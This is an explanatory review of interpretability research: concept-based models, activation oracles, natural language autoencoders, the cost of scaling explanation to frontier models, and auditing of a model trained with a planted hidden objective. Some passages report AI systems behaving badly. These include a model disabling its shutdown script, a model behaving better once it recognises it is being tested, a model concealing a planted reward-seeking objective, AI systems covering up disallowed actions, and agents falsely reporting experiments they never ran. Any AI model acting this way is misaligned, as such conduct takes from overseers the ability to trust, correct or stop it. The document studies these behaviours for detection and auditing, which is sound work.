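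A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training concepts to match their labels could make the model look readable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. Every concept does affect the output, because it feeds directly into the scores. But the concern is partly right, because a coefficient labelled "coffee" could also carry other information useful for prediction, and the label would then misdescribe its effect.

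Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling independently on medical cases. It recognised 47 of the 132 dangerous situations in a set written by a physician and missed the other 85. The team then changed the strength of 20 concepts associated with each type of danger. The best setting corrected 17 of the missed cases but made 25 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the chosen concepts gave no measurable advantage. The best setting switched the danger concepts off rather than strengthening them, which suggests that the changes mostly disrupted the model.

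The test may have been unfair to Steerling, though. The team judged the answers by searching for keywords, such as words for emergencies, and Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that Steerling is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The result is a good reason to doubt that steering by concept corrects medical errors, but it is weak evidence about simpler uses, such as changing the topic of a text.

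### Larger models, less explained

The methods that reach the largest models explain the smallest part of them:

| Method | Largest model | What people can read | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million weights | Pieces of all attention and MLP matrices | How pieces interact in nonlinear functions, and why the importance network selects them |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small as a whole, one matrix of Qwen-3-8B | Pieces linked to features | Whether the pieces still work in other combinations |
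| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | Complex behaviour, and most of what ordinary models do |
| Steerling-8B | 8.4 billion weights | Each concept's contribution to a token's score | How the transformer computes the concepts |

The compute needed to build a readable model also depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Weight sparsity constrains every computation in the model and multiplies the compute by at least 100. Steerling's concept layer constrains only the final step, so it can add little compute. That makes it a poor guide to what it would take to make an entire eight-billion-weight model readable.

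Even the small model that VPD decomposed doesn't yet have a full representation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function relating them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. They have begun to study how pieces combine inside the MLP's neurons, and preliminary results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been.

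## Can internal states be translated into words?

A feature, a neuron or a piece of a weight matrix is readable only once someone works out what it stands for. Some researchers try to skip this step by training a second language model to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary English. These descriptions often contain real information about the first model's state, including information that isn't in its input text. They also contain many false details, and the usual measure of their quality doesn't show whether they are true.

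### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started each oracle from a copy of the model it would read. The oracle's prompt consists of a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

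h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracle then writes its answer in the ordinary way.

The team trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about a system prompt (the operator's instructions to a chatbot), such as what tone the prompt prescribes. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. This kind needs no labels, so it can be made from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

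The harder tests required information that wasn't in the text. In one, models trained to play the game Taboo gave hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with such extra training, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the input was only "My name is" followed by a name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly. The oracles matched or beat the best existing method on three of four tasks from earlier auditing research.

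These scores are still low for a tool that people would rely on, and an oracle usually answers even when it is guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any language model could, so some right answers may be less impressive than they look. The same paper improves the oracles with better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions, but expects the largest gains to come from better training tasks that need no labels.

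### Into words and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May 2026 and applied it to three of Anthropic's models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

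1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a text z of four or five short passages, about 500 tokens in all.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original activation. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

Like an SAE, an NLA learns to compress activations and rebuild them, but the compressed form is a piece of English text. Training minimises the average of

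‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because it has to choose whole words, and the error can't flow back through such choices. The team therefore trained it by reinforcement learning: it writes descriptions, and training makes those with a small reconstruction error more likely. Both parts learn at the same time.

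This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate to what the activation means. A verbalizer that started as an exact copy of the model wrote nonsense, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team fixed this with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. A penalty during reinforcement learning kept the verbalizer close to this style. Opus 4.5 saw only the texts, so the verbalizer learned to describe internal states from another model's guesses.

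The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

For example, if the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between reconstructions and the original activations, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The measured FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

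### Tests on three Claude models

To see whether better reconstruction makes descriptions more informative, the team used five tests in which they knew something that the activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three models, sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start. The team notes that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare NLAs with each other, but they don't show that an NLA is needed to get the answers.

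The descriptions also made many false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. This error was typical in that the theme was right but the detail was wrong. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes and not relying on single claims.

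The team also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

The strongest evidence is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. The team gave Opus 4.6 the carrot-grabbing line from the earlier rhyming experiment, and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

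In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention the new answer, so it can't have worked just by making a word it named more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Both experiments also tested only a few words in much longer descriptions.

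### Why a good reconstruction isn't enough

The reconstructor needs text that distinguishes one activation from others, and a wrong description can do that as well as a right one. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, but it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. Training also reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. Zhang and Turner avoid calling the implausible claims false, because they could in principle be true of the model's computation.

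Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading text. Suppose a verbalizer swaps "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it reads. If σ stands for the swap and σ⁻¹ for its reversal, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

If an NLA swaps meanings in its descriptions and its reconstructor reverses the swap, every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions gets the meaning backwards. The proof shows that such an NLA could exist, but not that training produces one. The French translations would have exposed a simple swap, because the reconstructor wouldn't have learned to reverse it in French. Denamganaï also had the reconstructor from one NLA family read another family's descriptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor picked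 out true statements as well as the original did, so there was no sign of a private code. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did somewhat better.

Ordinary English can mislead too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The description is scored by how closely the vector reconstructed from it matches the original, not by whether the explanation is true. If the list of words is enough to identify the activation, someone could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction.

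Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstruction depends on whether the claims in a description are true. When they deleted single claims, removing a true one usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim on a related topic also hurt more than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if a claim that is close to the truth helps the reconstruction even when it is false. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, and none about what the model was doing with it.

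The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The NLA's developers call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims and treat descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods. But Šekrst and Geld point out that other methods are hardest to find where people most want NLAs, such as for learning whether a model secretly suspects it is being tested. Descriptions mention tests more often during evaluations than during normal use, but an internal state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same pattern.

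Their paper contains no experiments but proposes a practical one. Researchers could edit only the explanatory part of a description and steer the model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction, as in the rabbit experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, the model's behaviour can confirm or refute that part. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates faithfulness claim by claim, based on whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. Even a description that passed that test wouldn't necessarily describe what the model computes next.

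### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions in practice, using 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, then made eight false rivals by changing one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model acted as judge and had to pick out the true account from various kinds of evidence. Its score was

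gain = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

where accuracy is how often the true account ranks above a rival, and the floor is the accuracy with evidence from an unrelated conversation.

| Evidence the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |
| Full transcript | 92–100% |

With a floor of 60%, a gain of 12% would mean preferring the true account about 65% of the time. The descriptions did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. They therefore show fairly well which conversation the model was reading, but not its exact details. This fits the pattern of errors Anthropic's team found.

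The comparison with the transcript is a little unfair, since the conversation shows which account is true and no other evidence could do better. The NLAs were also for much smaller models than Opus 4.6. But telling whether a model is planning one thing or something similar requires this kind of precision.

### Do descriptions add anything to the transcript?

An NLA is most useful if it reveals something that people can't learn by reading the model's input and output. But much of the reconstruction score can be achieved from the input text alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that was given the activations at 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied a run of 11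 tokens from the text on average. Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the text too, but they can't copy all of it because their descriptions are shorter than the passages used in training.

The best evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text comes from comparing two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through Taboo models and their originals, subtracted one activation from the other and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where both versions had processed the same few standard words. The secret word can't have come from that text, so it must have come from the change in the model.

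The same team tested whether NLA descriptions change as expected when activations are added and subtracted, using analogies like the earlier one with "king" and "queen". The right target word appeared in 80–87% of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. This suggests that the verbalizer responds consistently to directions in activation space, even for vectors unlike any in its training data.

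Bazzani and Mossing tested a different kind of hidden knowledge by asking Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. The descriptions made explicit what Qwen had encoded but couldn't report, though a stronger model could have found the same information in the text.

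Knowing why a model gave an answer is harder. In another of their tests, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option 30 times and then a wrong one. When Qwen chose the marked wrong option, a judge had to decide from the description whether the square was the cause. Neither longer training nor an improved NLA raised the score. Bazzani and Mossing also cite later work by Karvonen and coauthors, where NLAs and similar methods gave no advantage over the transcript in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about such questions.

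Denamganaï's results suggest otherwise for at least two models. In a similar experiment with hints, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so the translation into words lost most of that information.

### Improving the descriptions

Some of these faults have partial remedies. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, which improved most of their scores. They also had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Limiting it to a short final phase made the descriptions much more accurate and kept them about as specific.

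After the first 100 steps, further training made the descriptions less useful for working out a book's period or the technique behind a maths answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This may be because the text is limited in length and has to hold whatever helps the reconstructor most, and an intermediate step in a calculation may not help much.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, reading out short phrases instead of whole descriptions. The Jacobian lens can show the token "black" but can't distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee". The paper's Concept Lens has the model complete such tokens into candidate phrases, derives a vector for each phrase, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation. On questions with an unstated intermediate phrase, the right phrase was among the top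 ten results 37% or 55% of the time, depending on which lens supplied the tokens. Because every phrase has its own vector, researchers can swap one vector for another and check whether the answer changes, which is much harder with each claim in a long description.

### One reader for many models

An NLA or oracle normally reads activations only from the model it was built from. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that existing NLAs still work on lightly retrained versions of that model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest of the four models tested. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model to read activations from several model families. A small adapter for each model and layer turns an activation into a series of artificial tokens that the shared language model can process. Adding another model requires training only a new adapter.

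This worked about as well as training a separate reader. On Qwen3-4B, a reader first trained for Llama scored 0.347 for similarity to the reference answers, and one trained for Qwen3-4B scored 0.344. Using a reader with four billion weights for a model with 12 billion also cut the training time by more than half. But the texts were at most 64 tokens long, and the adapter first learned to reproduce them word for word. The scores therefore mainly measure how much of a short text can be recovered from an activation, not how well a reader can explain a large model's reasoning.

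### One layer at one moment

Even a perfectly accurate description would cover only one token at one layer. On the question about Dallas, it could show that the model had reached Texas, as the Jacobian lens does, but not how it got there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs don't reveal a model's algorithms or how its representations combine across layers. A reader also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. The choice of layer affects which concepts a description includes. In one model, an NLA trained just before the middle layer picked up a concept that one trained two-thirds of the way through missed.

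A description of every state would still leave out the steps between states. It would also be very long. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and the team found it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, even at a single layer. A full representation would also require the model to work when run on the reconstructed activations, and an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 does not show how well it would. NLAs are better suited to producing readable snapshots, which can help researchers decide where in a computation to look and what to test there with an intervention or an attribution graph.

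## What would it take at frontier scale?

A large AI company could probably afford to have agents describe every neuron in a frontier-scale model. Explaining how the neurons work together is a far larger task, because each neuron has more than 100 million possible connections. Agents could do much of that work too, but nobody has a reliable way to check it at that scale. The leading teams disagree about whether a full representation is still the right goal.

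### 254 million descriptions

Kimi K3 makes a convenient test case because its dimensions are public. If its shared experts are the same size as the others, the layer and expert counts given earlier imply

92 × (896 + 2) × 3,072 ≈ 254 million neurons

At an hour per neuron, people would need about 127,000 working years to describe them all. The cost of using agents depends mainly on how much they read and write. Suppose the model behind the agent costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, roughly what AI companies have charged for their smaller models:

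| Work per neuron | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per neuron | Cost for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label based on example texts | 10,000 | 500 | $0.0125 | $3.2 million |
| A few experiments | 100,000 | 5,000 | $0.125 | $32 million |
| A thorough investigation | 1 million | 50,000 | $1.25 | $317 million |

A model five times as expensive would raise the last figure to about $1.6 billion. Investigating each neuron's two poles separately could double any of these figures.

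The agents also need texts that activate each neuron. To find them, K3 would have to process perhaps 10 billion tokens, the size of the corpus in Goodfire's study. At two operations per active weight per token, that takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of what it took to train GPT-3. Most of the money would therefore go on the descriptions. Short descriptions would still omit most of the facts stored in the weights.

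### 126 million connections per neuron

A neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. A model with L layers of n neurons each has nL neurons, but the number of pairs in different layers is

n² · L(L − 1) / 2

K3 has about 2.76 million neurons per layer (n) and 92 layers (L), which gives 3.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, or about 126 million per neuron. Doubling the neurons in each layer doubles the number of descriptions but quadruples the number of pairs. Explaining every pair would cost $32 billion, even at a ten-thousandth of a cent each.

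Most pairs probably don't need explaining. Their strengths all derive from 2.8 trillion weights, so there are about 11,000 pairs per weight, and many of the connections must be too weak to matter. Few neurons matter on any one token. If K3 needed the same 7.8% of its running neurons as the Qwen model Goodfire studied, it would need about 400,000 per token, which form 78 billion pairs. The true share may be lower, since inneratom-ai found that it falls as models without experts grow. With a tenth as many neurons, there would still be 780 million pairs.

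A list of pairs would also be incomplete. K3 mixes the outputs of its earlier blocks differently for each input, so the strength of a connection changes with the prompt. Its neurons also multiply signals, so one neuron's effect can depend on the activity of others. A usable account would have to group neurons and connections into larger units that behave predictably, and nobody knows how few such units would be enough.

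### Dictionaries and decompositions

Researchers could instead train a feature dictionary for each of K3's 93 layers. A dictionary with 16 million entries, the same number as the GPT-4 SAE, would have about 229 billion weights, because each entry needs two vectors of 7,168 numbers. The 93 dictionaries together would have about 21 trillion weights, more than seven times as many as K3.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token. Training the 93 dictionaries on 40 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-4, would take 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot's training of K3 would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations if it used 30 trillion tokens, so the dictionaries would add roughly a quarter to that total. Skipping inactive entries could cut the dictionaries' computation by up to a factor of six.

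That is feasible, but with the GPT-4 SAE substituted in, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries and more text. To capture concepts that occur once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need the billion live entries estimated earlier and a trillion tokens of training text, so that each concept appears 1,000 times. Training the dictionary for one layer would then take more than four times as much compute as training K3, under the same assumption.

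Decomposing the weights is further from working at frontier scale. The model that VPD split into pieces had 24 attention and MLP matrices, while K3 has about 250,000 matrices in its experts alone. If VPD's requirements grew in proportion to the model, the network that rates the pieces would have 22 trillion weights, and training it would take twice as much compute as training K3. Nobody has tested whether they would grow in proportion.

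### Long reasoning and short-lived models

Most explanations so far cover one token of output after a short prompt. Frontier models read long documents, reason for thousands of tokens and call other programs. In a text of n tokens, a standard attention head computes n(n + 1)/2 attention weights, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. Nearly all of these weights may be close to zero, but an explanation still has to cover why the head attended to a few tokens and not the rest.

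Reasoning further multiplies the work. While K3 writes 10,000 tokens, its neurons produce about 51 billion activations. A natural language autoencoder that described every layer at every token would write 465 million tokens. Generating these descriptions would cost only about $2,300 at the prices above, but a person would need more than ten working years to read them.

The steps are also hard to link. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that methods based on derivatives also can't trace an influence back through this random choice.

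Often the written reasoning is enough. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

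Models also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about four months after K3. Describing all of K3's neurons in that time would mean finishing 24 every second. Some of the descriptions might carry over to a successor that starts from the same weights, since Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. A model trained from scratch would need new descriptions.

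### What agents do already

Agents already do much of the routine work, such as describing the neurons in Tigges and colleagues' study. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a description could tell a neuron's different modes apart. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for detecting or steering a behaviour, based on example texts, existing descriptions and J-lens readouts. They also did this with a simple similarity search, so not every step needs an agent.

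Cammarata wants agents to look at how neurons relate, watch data flow through them and test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", which is closer to ordinary science. This is more ambitious than labelling, because the agents would also have to decide what is worth explaining.

How far automation can go depends on what a computer can verify. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated progress in interpretability is likely, but that a naive version may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Predicting a neuron's activation is such a problem, because a computer can compare the prediction with the real activation. Detecting a model's hidden goal is such a problem only if someone put the goal there, because otherwise there is no known answer to check against.

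### Checking millions of findings

Agents also misreport their own work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents MechEvalAgent, which evaluates interpretability research done by agents. It checks whether the work followed its plan, whether the results hold up when the experiments are rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. One failure was that agents claimed to have done ablation studies when the code showed they had not. The evaluator is itself an agent, and according to the talk, there are no tools yet for evaluating such evaluators.

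Interpretability research can also mislead when it is done honestly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared by chance to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

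At K3's scale, even a strict test would produce many false findings. A test that wrongly links one in 1,000 irrelevant neurons to deception will flag about 254,000 irrelevant neurons. A test of connections with a one-in-a-million error rate could produce 32 billion false links. Méloux and colleagues propose treating explanations as statistical estimates with stated uncertainty and testing them against explicit alternatives. For example, an agent could run its whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model and count how many findings it still gets.

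### If the explainers are unreliable

If 95% of an agent's neuron descriptions are right and the errors are independent, an explanation that relies on 20 of them has only a 36% chance of containing no error. People could at least estimate the error rate to within about half a percentage point by checking the descriptions of 10,000 randomly chosen neurons.

Spot checks are much less effective if the errors are concentrated where they matter. Suppose an agent mislabels just 100 neurons, all of them involved in deceiving users. A random sample of 10,000 neurons would have only a 0.4% chance of including any of them. The agent could make these errors unintentionally, since an agent with the same training as the model under study might misread the same things.

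Experiments on the model are a better safeguard than the agent's own report, as long as independent software runs them. If a description is wrong, activations simulated from it should usually fail to match the real ones, and interventions based on it should have unexpected effects. But an agent that also chooses the test texts could avoid those that would expose the error, so the people checking would need to choose some of the tests themselves or have a different model do it.

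The explainer model could be an older, weaker one that people have more reason to trust. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt claims that weaker models can interpret larger ones, citing the hypothesis that different models converge on similar representations of the world. The hypothesis is least likely to hold for what the stronger model has learned that the weaker one hasn't, which is also where people would most need the explanation.

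### Google DeepMind judges by results

Google DeepMind's team has reasons besides the costs above for not aiming at complete understanding. Smith and colleagues were disappointed by the field's progress and saw no sign that the error in feature dictionaries would go away or that readable-by-design models would become cheap enough. They also cited self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one, so ablation understates what the removed part did. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

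*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Nanda, also describes two cases that influenced the decision. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases, and finding it had not required a dictionary, let alone a full representation.

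The other case was the team's own work on SAEs. They spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction scores and, in Nanda's view, didn't learn much. They learned more once they tried to use SAEs for something. The team now bases its research on proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. An example is giving a model a hidden goal and seeing whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it.

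The team doesn't rule out that reverse engineering could succeed with more time. A complicated method would change their minds if it verifiably worked on an important task, but a better reconstruction score would not. They want research to produce useful results within about ten years, so they accept that someone confident that advanced AI is much further away may not share their urgency.

One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that asking for a payoff within ten years steers people away from work like theirs. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Nobody can settle this by looking at interpretability alone, but the new policy does risk rejecting a good theory that is still too immature to help with any task.

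### Anthropic's more urgent problems

Anthropic's reasons, according to Lindsey, mostly concern what its safety work needs now. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and what in its situation led to the decision. Models' written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to their thinking, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal states into text is proving tractable.

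These reasons don't rule out a return to the older goal. The case for returning would be stronger if investigations repeatedly failed because nobody could connect the snapshots into a mechanism, or if a decomposition answered such questions better than the text-based tools do. If the partial tools keep working, Anthropic has little reason to go back.

### Leo Gao's defence of complete understanding

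Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the papers on the GPT-4 SAE and on weight-sparse transformers, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, as a personal view. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each printout and can mislead. A proper debugger reveals many false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's, and thinks people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

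Gao also points to progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Weight-sparse models do tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Those models are small and specially trained, but Gao hopes that fully understanding a model like GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to understand. If so, explaining K3 could take far less work than an estimate that treats every neuron as a new problem would suggest.

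Researchers could test whether this is working in two ways: by replacing a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations, and by applying causal scrubbing to its circuits. In both cases the model should perform as well as before. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Steady gains on stricter tests would support the ambitious programme, while scores that stayed at zero for years would be strong evidence against it. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

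One reply to Gao's post argues that the goal is unattainable even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. Being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and so understanding the whole model. The reply also asks how settling for a well-supported answer would differ from pragmatic interpretability. This is a strong objection to claims of certainty but a weaker one to Gao's programme, since a debugger is useful without proving that a program has no bugs.

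Another reader defends the programme on different grounds. If developers use a partial tool to train or select models, they may end up with models whose problems the tool can't detect. An explanation of what causes a problem might be harder to evade and would let developers fix the problem at its source. This reader suspects the real disagreement is about whether the ambitious work can succeed in time, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

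### Goodfire's optimism

Cammarata is optimistic because readable neurons would let researchers start on the circuits without first training a dictionary, a second model that untangles the concepts. Researchers would still have to work out the connections between neurons. Goodfire plans to have agents do this by running very large numbers of experiments, so its plan depends on finding a way to check the agents' work.

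Cammarata also suggests what could refute the essay's thesis. Cammarata knows of no published circuit, apart from the reinterpreted car circuit, that seems to hide a feature among unrelated neurons. A confirmed example in a modern language model would count directly against the thesis, and many would undermine it. A failure on the unusual inputs that testingthewaters proposes would also undermine it. Gao's first measurement, applied to all the neurons at once, would be an even harder test.

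## How would it help people audit and monitor models?

AI companies already look inside their models when they test them before release, monitor them in use or investigate failures. Their tools show only part of what a model computes, but have helped explain real problems. A full representation would be most useful for showing that a problem is absent, because a partial view can reveal a harmful mechanism but can't rule out another one elsewhere in the model.

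### A planted objective

An alignment audit checks whether a model has objectives that its developers didn't intend. Auditors of an ordinary model can't know what they have missed, so in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers practised on a model in which colleagues had planted an objective.

The planted objective was to please reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this setup, the model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The model also acted on biases left out of this further training, which suggests that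 it had learned a general objective and not just 47 habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Anthropic reports that three succeeded. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended on access to the training data. When Bricken and coauthors gave the task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that didn't mention the invented study. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for the incriminating documents.

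### Agents that read descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into English, could succeed without the training data. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original exercise. They gave the agent different combinations of tools: conversation with the audited model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an NLA and a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the audited model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

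Agents with an NLA could win without access to the training data, and the NLA had been trained only on generic text. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, which described the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases". SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

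However, NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they usually found the invented study there almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The team had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules undervalued it. That seems reasonable, but it makes the comparison more favourable to NLAs than it would have been under the original rules.

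The choice of layer mattered too, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. With a full representation, the auditor wouldn't have to pick the right layer or trigger an odd habit first. They could look up everything in the model that represents reward models and trace its effects, including any habits nobody had noticed.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published a model with the same kind of hidden objective, along with its training data, so outside researchers can now try other tools on the same problem.

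### Models that recognise tests

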